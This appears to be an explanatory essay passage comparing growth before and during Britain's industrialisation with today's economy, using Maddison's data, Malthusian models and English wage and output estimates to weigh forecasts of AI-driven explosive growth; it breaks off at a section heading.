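# Industrial growth began from near-stagnation, AI arrives amid steady growth: what the different starting points imply

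## The economy that industrialised and the economy AI is entering

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from an economy of farms and workshops to one of machines, factories and fossil fuel. It began in Britain in the eighteenth century and spread to much of the world over the next two hundred years. Before it, world output took two centuries or more to double, while at recent rates it doubles in about 23 years.

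Forecasters of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the industrial revolution as a yardstick. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) explains that if industrial growth broke sharply with everything before it, then new technology can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy by itself. But industrialisation started in a country where farming was the largest occupation and where better methods had mostly led to a larger population rather than a richer one. AI is arriving in a world economy that already grows about 3 percent a year. If industrialisation raised growth many times over, should anyone expect AI to do the same from such a different starting point?

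If AI raised growth by as much as industrialisation did, that could mean multiplying the growth rate by the same factor or adding the same number of percentage points. The economic historian Angus Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1-2001 AD*, put world growth at 0.32 percent a year between 1500 and 1820 and at 3.05 percent between 1973 and 2001. Growth therefore rose by a factor of nine and a half, or by 2.7 percentage points. Both describe the same rise from the early rate, but they give very different results when applied to today's 3.1 percent. Multiplying by nine and a half gives growth of about 30 percent a year, with output doubling in under three years. Adding 2.7 points gives 5.8 percent, with output doubling every twelve years, a pace that several countries have kept up for decades.

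Economists call the larger outcome explosive growth, meaning that world output grows about ten times as fast as now, often defined as more than 30 percent a year. The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated it in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023, assuming AI could do most or all of the tasks that people now do. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. Besiroglu argued that growth had accelerated by this much before, with farming and again with industry. Clancy accepted the precedent but doubted that it applied to AI.

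### Measuring growth

Total output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. The usual measure is gross domestic product, or GDP. Output per head is total output divided by the population. In 2001 the world's 6.15 billion people produced goods and services worth about 37.2 trillion dollars at 1990 prices, or about 6,050 dollars per head.

Total output can rise a great deal while output per head stays the same. In Maddison's figures for China, total output grew from 83 billion dollars in 1700 to 229 billion in 1820, but output per head was 600 dollars in both years because population grew by the same proportion. Growth in total output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per head.

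Productivity is the output obtained from given amounts of land, labour and capital (tools, buildings and machines). Suppose a farm with ten workers, fifty acres and one set of tools harvests 100 tonnes of grain. If a better crop rotation raises the harvest to 110 tonnes from the same workers, land and tools, productivity has risen by 10 percent. If the farm instead doubles its workers, land and tools and harvests 200 tonnes, productivity has not changed.

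Doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a given growth rate, about 70 divided by the rate in percent. Output doubles in roughly 220 years at 0.32 percent a year and in about 23 years at 3.1 percent. The approximation is less accurate at high rates. At 30 percent a year, it gives 2.3 years, but output takes 2.6 years to double.

A frontier economy already uses the best available technology and must invent to grow. A poorer economy can grow faster by adopting technology that richer ones already use, which is called catch-up growth. Japan is the standard example. In 1950 its output per head was a fifth of the American level, and over the next 23 years it grew 8.1 percent a year, against 2.5 percent in the United States. By 1973 Japan had reached about two thirds of the American level, and from then until 2001 its output per head grew an average of 2.1 percent a year.

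Besiroglu cites the double-digit growth of several East Asian economies as evidence that very fast growth is possible. Their growth shows that an economy can build and reorganise at that speed, but those countries could copy methods already used elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### World growth since the year 1

The table shows Maddison's average annual growth rates for the world, in percent, and the doubling time implied by each growth rate of total output.

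| Period | Population | Output per head | Total output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | over 5,000 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.11 | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93 | 2.92 | 4.90 | 14 years |
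| 1973–2001 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 3.05 | 23 years |

The main source of growth changed along with its rate. Population growth accounted for about five sixths of the rise in world output from 1500 to 1820. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* reports that from 1000 to 1820 income per head rose by about half while population rose fourfold. After 1820, rising output per head accounted for more than half of growth in most periods. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project new 2023 update illuminates origins of modern economic growth* reports that world output per head rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, which is only 1.3 percent a year, compounded.

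Much of the nearly tenfold rise in world growth came from growth speeding up in other countries and from faster population growth, rather than from a tenfold rise in the United Kingdom, where the acceleration began. Total output there grew about 1.0 percent a year from 1700 to 1820, 2.05 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 1.90 percent from 1870 to 1913, so its growth rate roughly doubled. Growth in output per head rose proportionally more, from about 0.3 percent a year to between 1.0 and 1.3 percent.

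Maddison warned that estimates for years before 1820 rest on weaker documentation and more conjecture. Output per head in the year 1000, for example, is put at exactly 400 dollars in western Europe, eastern Europe, Latin America and North America, a sign of that conjecture. The population estimates are better documented than those for output per head.

Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who continue Maddison's project, have graded the estimates by region on a scale from high quality to low. For 1820, they grade western Europe, East Asia and the group containing the United States "moderate", the third of four grades, which means research from indirect data. They give every other region the lowest grade. In their notes to the 2023 edition of the database, reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, they write that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900,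 and that researchers often infer the output of pre-industrial economies from wages and the size of towns. Coverage of the years before 1820 has nonetheless grown from 158 observations in Maddison's original dataset to close to 2,800 in the 2023 edition.

New research has substantially revised some estimates of early growth. Maddison estimated that output per head in China, which by his count produced a third of world output in 1820, was flat through the eighteenth century. Two independent teams have since found that it fell by about a third, as Bolt and van Zanden report. For England, different kinds of evidence even suggest opposite trends. An influential series shows building workers' wages falling by 60 percent between 1500 and 1800, while Maddison estimated that British output per head more than doubled between 1500 and 1820. He rejected the wage series as a guide to the whole economy,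 partly because building workers were only about 5 percent of the workforce in 1700.

These errors have little effect on the broad contrast. If Maddison's figure for world output per head in 1500 were wrong by a fifth in either direction, growth in total output from 1500 to 1820 would still be between 0.26 and 0.39 percent a year, around a tenth of the modern rate. But the data are too imprecise for fine comparisons between early centuries, or for dating exactly when growth accelerated.

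### The two starting points side by side

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026).

| | Britain, about 1700–1760 | World economy, 2025–2026 |
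|---|---|---|
| Growth of total output | About 1 percent a year (average for 1700–1820) | 3.5 percent in 2025, 3.1 percent forecast for 2026 |
| Population response | Higher incomes tended to raise population | Richer societies have fewer children |
| Workers in farming | 56 percent in 1700, on an older estimate | About a quarter |
| Investment, share of output | Under a tenth | About a quarter |
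| Exports, share of output | Roughly a tenth | More than a quarter |
| Taxation, share of output | Roughly a tenth | About a third in rich countries, less in most poor ones |

The rows for investment, exports and taxation, and the modern farming share, are textbook orders of magnitude rather than figures from Maddison or the IMF. They show the rough size of the gap but are too imprecise for finer calculations. The British farming share is Maddison's, and newer reconstructions tend to put it lower. His benchmark years skip from 1700 to 1820, so the British growth rate includes the first decades of industrialisation and probably overstates growth before 1760.

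The difference in the population row is one of kind. Britain in 1700 still resembled a Malthusian economy in many ways. In such an economy, rising incomes increase population, and more people on limited land push incomes back down. Most countries today have been through the demographic transition, the shift after which richer societies had fewer children instead of more.

The contrast in growth rates is much larger for the world as a whole than for the leading economies. World growth was 0.32 percent a year before 1820 and is 3.1 percent now, about ten times as high. Britain, the first country to industrialise, grew about 1 percent a year in the eighteenth century, and the IMF forecasts 2.3 percent for the United States in 2026, little more than twice that rate. "Near-stagnation" describes the world economy before industrialisation better than it describes Britain, where output per head was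 already twice the world average in 1700.

Today's 3.1 percent is also an average of different growth rates. The IMF expects 2.1 percent from the advanced economies in 2026 and 3.7 percent from emerging and developing ones, with India at 7 percent and China at 4.5. Much of the world figure is therefore catch-up growth, and the advanced economies' rate of about 2 percent is the better baseline for judging how much AI might speed up invention at the frontier. The world figure also depends on how countries are weighted. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a second version of its forecast at market exchange rates, which gives rich, slower-growing countries more weight and so usually yields a lower world figure. According to ABC News' account of the forecast, the AI boom is already offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas, so 2026 is not a purely pre-AI baseline.

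### Speed and shape

An economy's starting point could affect both how long a growth transition takes and how fast growth becomes, but a shorter transition doesn't necessarily lead to faster growth. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power's gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy. Computers brought gains sooner. Kishtainy thinks AI may likewise affect productivity faster than earlier technologies did, though the effect may not be as large as in the most optimistic forecasts. A modern economy might adopt a technology in twenty years where Britain took eighty, yet grow only a little faster than before.

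The starting point could also affect the shape of the transition. An economy growing at 3 percent a year could speed up in several ways. In a step, growth jumps to 6 percent within a few years and stays there. In a slow rise, growth rises to 6 percent over a century, and people living through it may not notice a break. In a continuing acceleration, known as hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger. If the first doubling took 23 years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 years. Some physical limit would stop a real economy from following that path to its end, but the economy could follow it for a while.

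World growth rates do not show whether industrialisation was a continuous acceleration or a jump to a faster, steady rate. Growth rose in most periods after 1500, which looks like acceleration, but it peaked between 1950 and 1973 and has been lower since. An average over 320 years cannot distinguish a gradual rise in growth from a constant rate that jumped at the end. AI Impacts points out that the difference matters for forecasts. If history is a series of growth modes, long periods each with a roughly steady typical rate, the present rate could persist until a new and perhaps much faster mode begins, whereas if history is one continuous acceleration, growth should already be rising.

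Views differ on how the modern starting point affects an AI-driven transition. It may make the transition faster, because the capital, trade links, governments and research laboratories that Britain took generations to build already exist. It may make the transition slower or smaller, because industrialisation freed economies from limits that no longer bind, and a rich economy has no comparable limits left to remove. Or it may matter little, because the outcome depends on what the new technology can do.

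## How a Malthusian economy turned better methods into more people

The Malthusian economy is named after Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who set out the argument in 1798. Economists have since expressed his argument as equations linking output, wages and population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, apply a version of these equations to England before and during industrialisation.

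### Output and wages on a fixed amount of land

In the simplest version, output depends on land, labour and the methods people use:

Y = A Z^a L^(1−a)

Y is total output, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, is land's share, the percentage by which output would rise with 1 percent more land. Land is a fixed factor, meaning that people cannot increase it as the economy grows, so Z stays the same.

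Suppose ten workers on fifty acres harvest 100 tonnes of grain, and land's share of output is one half. If the number of workers doubles while the land stays the same, the harvest rises by a factor of the square root of two, to about 141 tonnes. Each worker then produces about 7 tonnes instead of 10. Farmers face the same problem when a growing population has to plough poorer soil and work each field harder.

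If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

W = (1−a) A (Z/L)^a

The wage is a constant fraction of output per worker, and landowners receive the rest as rent. Wages grow at the rate of productivity growth minus a times the rate of population growth, where a is land's share of output. When that share is one half, a 4 percent increase in population lowers the wage by about 2 percent.

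Competition for workers is a strong assumption for a society with serfs and wage controls. But Bouscasse and colleagues point out that if employers underpaid workers by a constant proportion, wages would be lower but would grow at the same rate.

### Population growth and the long run

In the remaining equation, population grows faster when wages are higher. Malthus described two kinds of check on population, and higher incomes weaken both. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, as when couples marry later or use contraception. Positive checks raise the death rate, and include disease, war, exhausting work and extreme poverty.

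At some wage, births equal deaths and the population stays constant. That wage depends partly on hygiene, marriage customs and the level of violence, so it can be above the bare minimum for survival, and two societies with equally good farmers could settle at different incomes.

Now suppose a new crop rotation raises productivity by 10 percent, once and for all. Wages rise by 10 percent, and population grows until wages return to their original level. If land's share of output is one half, this takes 21 percent more people. Total output is then also 21 percent higher, so output per head is unchanged. Landowners are better off because rent per acre has risen along with total output.

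If productivity keeps improving, call its growth rate g and the growth rate of population n. Wages then grow at g − an. As long as that is above zero, wages rise, and rising wages speed up population growth. The process ends when an has caught up with g, which means that

n = g / a

In the long run, population grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by land's share, and income per head stops rising. Slower population growth would raise wages and lead to more births, while faster growth would lower wages.

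With productivity growth of 2 percent a decade and a land share of one half, population eventually grows 4 percent a decade. Better methods raise the wage by 2 percent each decade, but population growth lowers it by the same amount. Total output also grows 4 percent a decade, so output per person stays the same.

If production needed no land, a would be zero and population size would not affect the wage. The same productivity growth would then raise income per head by 2 percent every decade, or 22 percent in a century and 81 percent in three. If population were constant, total output would also grow by 2 percent a decade, more slowly than the 4 percent in the Malthusian economy. Because methods improve at the same rate in both economies, flat income per head is poor evidence that people had stopped finding better ones.

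Adding tools and buildings to the model does not change the long-run result, because a growing population can make more of them but not more land. Economists can also use the formula to estimate productivity growth from population growth. World population grew about 0.6 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500. Using a land share of 0.7, Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity grew about 0.4 percent a decade.

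### How long incomes could stay high

The formula gives the end point but not how long an economy takes to reach it. That depends on how strongly population responds to income. The strength of this response also affects the level at which income settles, because a population keeps growing only if the wage stays above the level at which births equal deaths. Faster productivity growth therefore leaves people permanently richer, even though their incomes eventually stop rising.

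The table compares two economies where, after a long standstill, productivity starts to grow 2 percent per decade. In one, land's share is one half and doubling income raises population growth per decade by 6 percentage points, the upper end of what Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England. In the other, production needs no land. Output per head starts at 100 in both.

| Years since growth began | Population growth per decade, with land | Output per head, with land | Output per head, without land |
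|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 118 | 122 |
| 200 | 2.4% | 130 | 149 |
| 300 | 3.0% | 139 | 181 |
| 500 | 3.6% | 149 | 269 |
| Long run | 4.0% | 155 | no limit |

For the first century, the two economies would be hard to tell apart. Incomes in the Malthusian economy would still be rising after 500 years, but only slightly. If productivity stopped improving, incomes would lose half their gains in about 150 years. Published estimates of this half-life for England range from about one century to more than four.

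Many pre-industrial societies grew rich for a time. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls these episodes efflorescences. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, describes them as spurts in which population and living standards rose together, along with cities and technology, without leading to industrialisation. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, lists examples from Athens and Rome to Song China and Golden Age Holland. Each began with a cluster of improvements in farming, transport, energy or government, but fast growth lasted only a few decades. Once the new methods had spread, no more large gains followed, and population growth used up what remained of the earlier ones.

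China under the Northern Song dynasty comes close to the textbook Malthusian pattern. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimate that total output rose 63 percent between 980 and 1020 while population rose by a third, so output per head rose 23 percent. Over the next hundred years, total output rose another 81 percent, but population grew to two and a half times its 1020 level. Output per head had fallen below its 980 level by 1090 and was 12 percent below it by 1120.

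Some details fit the model less well. Population grew fastest in the 1070s, when output per head was already 9 percent below its peak, and the simple model does not explain why incomes ended lower than they began. Broadberry and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are less certain than those for Europe.

Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, grew rapidly in the sixteenth century. The Dutch built better ships, drained land, burned peat and used wind power, and they took over much of Antwerp's trade when war ruined that city. Services rose from 48 percent of output in the 1540s to 65 percent in the 1560s. By Goldstone's account, output per head rose about 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s while population grew from 337,000 to 462,000. Total output therefore grew about 1.5 percent a year for half a century, faster than Britain's in the eighteenth century.

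Total output kept growing until the 1640s, but population kept pace with it. By the 1790s, output per head was only about 4 percent higher than in the 1590s. In the first decade of the 1700s, output per head was still within 5 percent of its peak, yet population fell from 876,000 in the 1670s to 783,000 in the 1750s. According to Malthus's theory, population should have grown when people were that well off.

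The economic historian Stephen Broadberry objects that "efflorescence" covers both the Chinese pattern, in which incomes rose and fell back, and the Dutch one, in which they rose and stayed up. Goldstone does allow for a ratchet effect, in which societies often kept the techniques and capital of a golden age. Broadberry (2020), in a reply also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, answers that if such ratchets had been normal, incomes would have trended upwards through most of world history. In his reading, incomes usually fell back, and Britain and Holland were exceptions.

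The Black Death, which killed around a third of Europe's population within three years, affected output per head differently across countries. In Italy output per head rose and then returned to its old level as population recovered, as the model implies. In Britain and the Netherlands it stayed high after population growth resumed in the mid-fifteenth century. Spain had no gain. It was thinly populated to begin with, and the loss of people broke up trading networks and reduced specialisation, which offset the benefit of more land per person. The simple model leaves out these trade benefits of a larger population.

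The British case is open to dispute. In the wage series that Bouscasse and colleagues use, English wages fell from 1450 to 1600 as the population recovered, much as Malthus would have expected. If wages instead stayed on a plateau after the population had recovered, a slow population response cannot by itself explain it, and productivity or trade must also have improved.

### Testing the model across countries

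Golden ages are a biased sample, because historians notice the societies that grew rich. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, instead compare countries across the world in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology should have had denser populations but not richer people.

For land, they combined the share of each country that is arable with an index of how well its soil and temperature suit farming. For technology, they used the number of years since most people in the area took up farming. Societies that started earlier had more time to develop writing, metalworking and transport, and the two economists confirmed that these societies tended to have more advanced technology in the years 1 and 1000. They also controlled for latitude, continent and access to coasts and rivers.

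Across 147 countries in 1500, land that was 1 percent more productive was associated with 0.58 percent more people per square kilometre, and a 1 percent longer history of farming was associated with 1.09 percent more. Some hidden advantage might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor also used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that lived in each region in prehistory. These species influenced when farming began, and Ashraf and Galor assume they had no other effect on population density thousands of years later. Using this method for 96 countries, they estimated a larger effect, with a 1 percent longer history of farming raising population density by about 2.1 percent.

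Incomes showed almost no such link. In the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, land that was 1 percent more productive went with 0.58 percent higher population density but only 0.04 percent higher income per head. A farming history that was 1 percent longer went with 1.34 percent higher density and 0.16 percent higher income per head. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

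The result for land is firmer than the one for technology. Allowing for sampling error, the effect of better land on income could be as high as about 0.1 percent, still less than a fifth of its effect on density. The upper limit for an early start is above 0.4 percent, so Ashraf and Galor's sample of 31 countries cannot rule out that technologically advanced societies were noticeably richer. The sample was also too small for them to repeat the check with wild species for income.

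The income data are a more serious weakness. They come from Maddison and include the repeated 400-dollar entries for the year 1000. With so many identical entries, incomes will look unrelated to technology whatever the truth was. Ashraf and Galor considered whether Maddison had filled gaps with Malthus in mind, which Maddison denied. They gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, and then to countries with larger populations. The effects on income stayed small, although in the year 1000 an earlier start to farming now went with slightly higher incomes. They also found that countries whose technology advanced more between 1000 BC and the year 1 had faster growth in population density over the following thousand years, with little difference in income.

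Critics of the Malthusian account have mostly studied single countries over a few centuries, and many find a weak population response. Besides the English estimates, Bouscasse and colleagues cite work by Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck on Valencia, where population recovered very slowly after Spain expelled the Moriscos, the descendants of converted Muslims, in 1609. Births and deaths may not have responded much to moderate changes in income. Parents who became richer may also have spent more on each child instead of having more children.

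A weak population response is compatible with what Ashraf and Galor found, because their comparison allows thousands of years for population to adjust. Even if income gains had a half-life of 400 years, only about 3 percent of a gain would remain after two thousand years. The model can therefore help explain why ancient differences in technology had so little lasting effect on incomes, even if it is a poor guide to how incomes changed in a particular country over a shorter period, such as 1500 to 1700.

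### Growth per head before and after industrialisation

The weak response also means that population growth can explain only part of the early stagnation. Because people were slow to turn higher incomes into larger families, rapid improvement in methods would have raised incomes for centuries. Incomes barely moved, which suggests that methods were improving slowly too.

Maddison's world figures allow a rough estimate of how much each mattered. Between 1500 and 1820 population grew 0.27 percent a year and output per head 0.05 percent. If the land share was one half, population growth reduced income growth by about 0.14 percentage points a year, so productivity must have grown about 0.19 percent a year. Between 1973 and 2001 output per head grew 1.41 percent a year, and land was a small enough part of production to ignore. Growth in output per head had risen 28-fold, but productivity growth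 had risen only seven- or eightfold. The rise in productivity growth would be about sixfold with a land share of 0.7 and about elevenfold with a share of 0.3. The calculation is crude because it counts growth from additional machines and buildings as productivity growth.

Much of the 28-fold rise therefore reflects a change in how the gains were used. Before industrialisation, most of them supported a larger population, and afterwards more of them raised income per person. The distortion is small in percentage points, since growth in output per head rose by 1.36 points and productivity growth by about 1.2. If one multiplies today's growth rate by the historical factor, the population effect greatly exaggerates the industrial break, but it hardly matters if one adds the historical increase instead.

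A modern economy cannot make that change again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) notes that labour now grows so slowly that economists usually treat its growth as independent of the economy. Better methods already raise output per head instead of population. If AI added one percentage point to productivity growth, output per head would grow about one point faster, before counting any extra investment. There would be no additional gain from freeing incomes from the pressure of population growth.

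Using total output avoids this problem because it includes growth in both population and income. But population growth supplied more than half of the growth in world output between 1973 and 2001. In an economy where higher incomes no longer lead to more births, that growth would have to come from another source.

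## When growth began in England and how gradually it rose

Estimates of world growth before 1820 rest partly on conjecture, but England has much better records. Medieval estate managers kept accounts of their crops, animals and tenants, and series of daily wages go back to the thirteenth century. Economic historians disagree about how much richer the country became before it had factories, but all the main estimates show some growth in the seventeenth century.

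### Reading productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse and colleagues start from the price-adjusted daily wage of unskilled building workers and the population of England, both in ten-year averages from 1250 to the 1860s. Few other economic series are as well measured over so long a period.

Until about 1600, wages and population mostly moved in opposite directions. Population grew and wages fell between 1250 and 1300. Plagues then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose steeply. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that production methods had improved little over those 330 years, because better methods would have let England support the same number of people at a higher wage. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level expected for the size of the population.

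To measure that rise, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how much a change in population affects wages when nothing else changes. They estimated this from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348, assuming it outweighed every other influence on wages at the time. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague. The comparison implies that losing 10 percent of the workforce raises wages by 7 or 8 percent.

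This method attributes any change in wages that population cannot explain to a change in productivity. If population grows by 20 percent while wages rise by 10 percent, productivity must have risen by about 25 percent, because population growth alone would have lowered wages by about 12 percent.

This broad definition of productivity includes gains from trade, colonies and better laws as well as from new techniques. If employers gradually lost the power to force people to work for low pay, that would also look like productivity growth, although Bouscasse and colleagues expect the effect to be small because the change was slow.

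The table gives their estimates of productivity growth, in percent per decade, from three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With tools and buildings added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version and report its results in their 2025 article. Growth of 2 percent a decade is slow, but over two centuries it raises productivity by almost half. England was therefore improving its methods for about 150 years before the 1760s, the usual start date for the Industrial Revolution.

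The growth estimates have sizable margins of error. Productivity may have grown by 1 to 4 percent a decade in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and by 3 to 8 percent afterwards, so the ranges overlap slightly. A 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues had put the rates at 3 and 6 percent. Growth before 1600 is estimated at zero, but it could have been anywhere from -1 to 1 percent a decade. English records are too imprecise to distinguish complete stagnation from the very slow improvement, about 0.4 percent a decade, that world population growth implies for the late Middle Ages.

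The starting date is uncertain too. The year 1600 is the most likely in every version, but in the simplest one the chance that growth had begun before 1640 is only 60 percent, rising to 73 percent for 1680. The date matters because some economists credit growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and made property more secure. If productivity had already been rising for decades, those reforms may have helped to sustain growth but could not have started it.

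Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising. This period is known as Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who blamed employers for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues instead argue that population growth held wages down while land was still scarce. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

They also estimate how quickly population responded to income. In their main version, the population would have taken 354 years to make up half its losses after a plague, or 116 years if they allow for changes in the number of days people worked. The main estimate is so imprecise that population may not have responded to wages at all, while the second shows a clear but weak response. The second version can also account for most of the population growth after 1740, because people who worked more days earned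 more in a year even when their daily wage was flat.

### Coal and the falling importance of land

The model's estimate of productivity growth after 1810 is either 16 or 5 percent a decade, depending on how much production still relied on land. If land was as important in 1860 as in 1700, tripling the population should have pushed wages down sharply. Wages rose instead, and in the model only an enormous improvement in methods can explain this. If land had become less important, population growth put less downward pressure on wages, so a smaller improvement is enough to explain the rise.

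Bouscasse and colleagues use rents to decide between these possibilities. When land keeps a constant share of output, rents rise as fast as total output. After 1760 the workforce and the stock of machines and buildings grew very quickly, but rents rose only modestly, which implies that land's share was falling. By their estimate, 1 percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760 and only 0.29 percent in 1860. Once employers had adjusted their tools and buildings, 10 percent more workers would have lowered wages by 6 or 7 percent before 1760 and about 4 percent in 1860.

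They attribute most of this change to coal. A horse needs pasture, a labourer needs food and a fire needs woodland, so an economy that runs on muscle and firewood needs more land to get more energy. Coal is mined from under the ground, so it can supply more energy without using much more land. The historian E. A. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show how far coal replaced the older sources. The amounts are in petajoules a year.

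| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| All other sources | 58 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 146 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Energy use rose almost elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all the increase came from coal. Coal already supplied half the country's energy in 1700, before the steam engines that Bouscasse and colleagues stress were in practical use. Much of that coal heated houses, especially in London, where firewood had become expensive.

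The model holds land's importance constant until 1760 because the data on capital begin only then. If coal was already relieving the pressure on woodland in the seventeenth century, that relief would appear in the model as productivity growth. Some of the estimated productivity growth of 2 percent a decade after 1600 may therefore have the same cause as the later fall in land's importance. The change around 1760 may also have been less abrupt than the model suggests.

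In this model, with land as important as it was in 1860, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have raised wages 19-fold, even if richer people had kept having more children. Wages could therefore have kept rising for a very long time without the demographic transition.

### Output, incomes and days worked

A team led by Stephen Broadberry instead added up what the country produced. Their estimates, described in Broadberry (2022), *British Economic Growth and Development*, cover England from 1270 to 1700 and Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. For farming, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, using manorial accounts for the Middle Ages, inventories of dead farmers' property for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and farm accounts after that. For industry, they used records such as those of wool and cloth exports, the output of tin mines and the number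 of blast furnaces at work.

The table shows the resulting growth rates in percent a year.

| Period | Population | Output per head | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1300s | 0.27 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| 1300s–1350s | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.64 |
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06 | 0.76 | −0.30 |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.21 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
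| 1600s–1650s | 0.51 | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| 1650s–1700 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34 | 0.74 | 2.08 |

Output per head roughly doubled between the 1270s and 1700, growing by an average of 0.18 percent a year, but not steadily. Nearly all of the increase came in the half-century after the Black Death and the half-century after 1650. In the other 330 years or so, gains and losses almost cancelled out.

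The economic historian Gregory Clark reached a much bleaker conclusion by adding up incomes instead of output. In his series, people during the Industrial Revolution were no richer than their ancestors 400 years earlier. Crafts and Mills (2016) note in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* that Clark nevertheless sees slow growth in output per head from about 1600.

Much of the gap between Clark's and Broadberry's estimates comes from the number of days people worked. Wage records usually give daily pay, so Clark had to assume the length of the working year, and he used 300 days throughout. Annual earnings in his series therefore change only when the daily wage does. If people in fact went from working 200 days a year to 300, their annual earnings would have risen by half without any change in daily pay.

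Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated the length of the working year by comparing daily wages with the pay of workers hired for a whole year. If a year's contract paid 250 times the daily wage, the worker probably worked about 250 days. They found that the working year became much shorter after the Black Death, returned to its earlier length by the early seventeenth century and then kept getting longer. Direct counts for parts of the period support their findings, though Clark had earlier co-authored an indirect estimate that showed only modest changes. The size of the increase is still disputed, but it is hard to defend the assumption that the working year stayed at 300 days for six centuries.

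The growth Broadberry finds is less impressive than it first appears, because some of the extra income came from people working more days a year. To isolate productivity growth, he subtracts the contributions of more workers, workdays, schooling, capital and farmland from the growth of output. By this measure, productivity fell by 0.19 percent a year between the 1450s and the 1640s, then rose by 0.49 percent a year until the 1690s, 0.31 percent until the 1830s and 0.36 percent until the 1860s.

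This brings Broadberry much closer to Bouscasse and colleagues than the headline figures suggest. Both date the first lasting rise in productivity to no earlier than the seventeenth century, but well before the factories. They disagree more about what came next, with productivity growth rising from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year in one account and barely changing in the other. They give land very different weights, and Broadberry counts education as a separate input, so he attributes to better-educated workers some of the growth that Bouscasse and colleagues count as productivity.

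Clark's productivity estimates are harder to reconcile with either. He calculates productivity from wages, rents and the return on capital, and finds it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the difference to a mistake in Clark's 2010 series, which made productivity appear to drop by more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected it in 2016. Another part comes from how each calculation weights land, labour and capital when their shares change.

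Much of what remains comes from rents and land's share of output. Medieval rents are hard to measure because tenants owed their lords many different things. Between 1250 and 1500, one of Clark's two versions falls by 32 percent and the other rises by 45 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid the problem by inferring rents before 1760 from their model, which makes their series smoother but more dependent on the model being right. In their favour, they get similar results with other wage series and with Broadberry's medieval population figures. Robert Allen's separate estimates for farming also point to a large rise, of 162 percent between 1500 and 1850.

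### A smaller break after 1760

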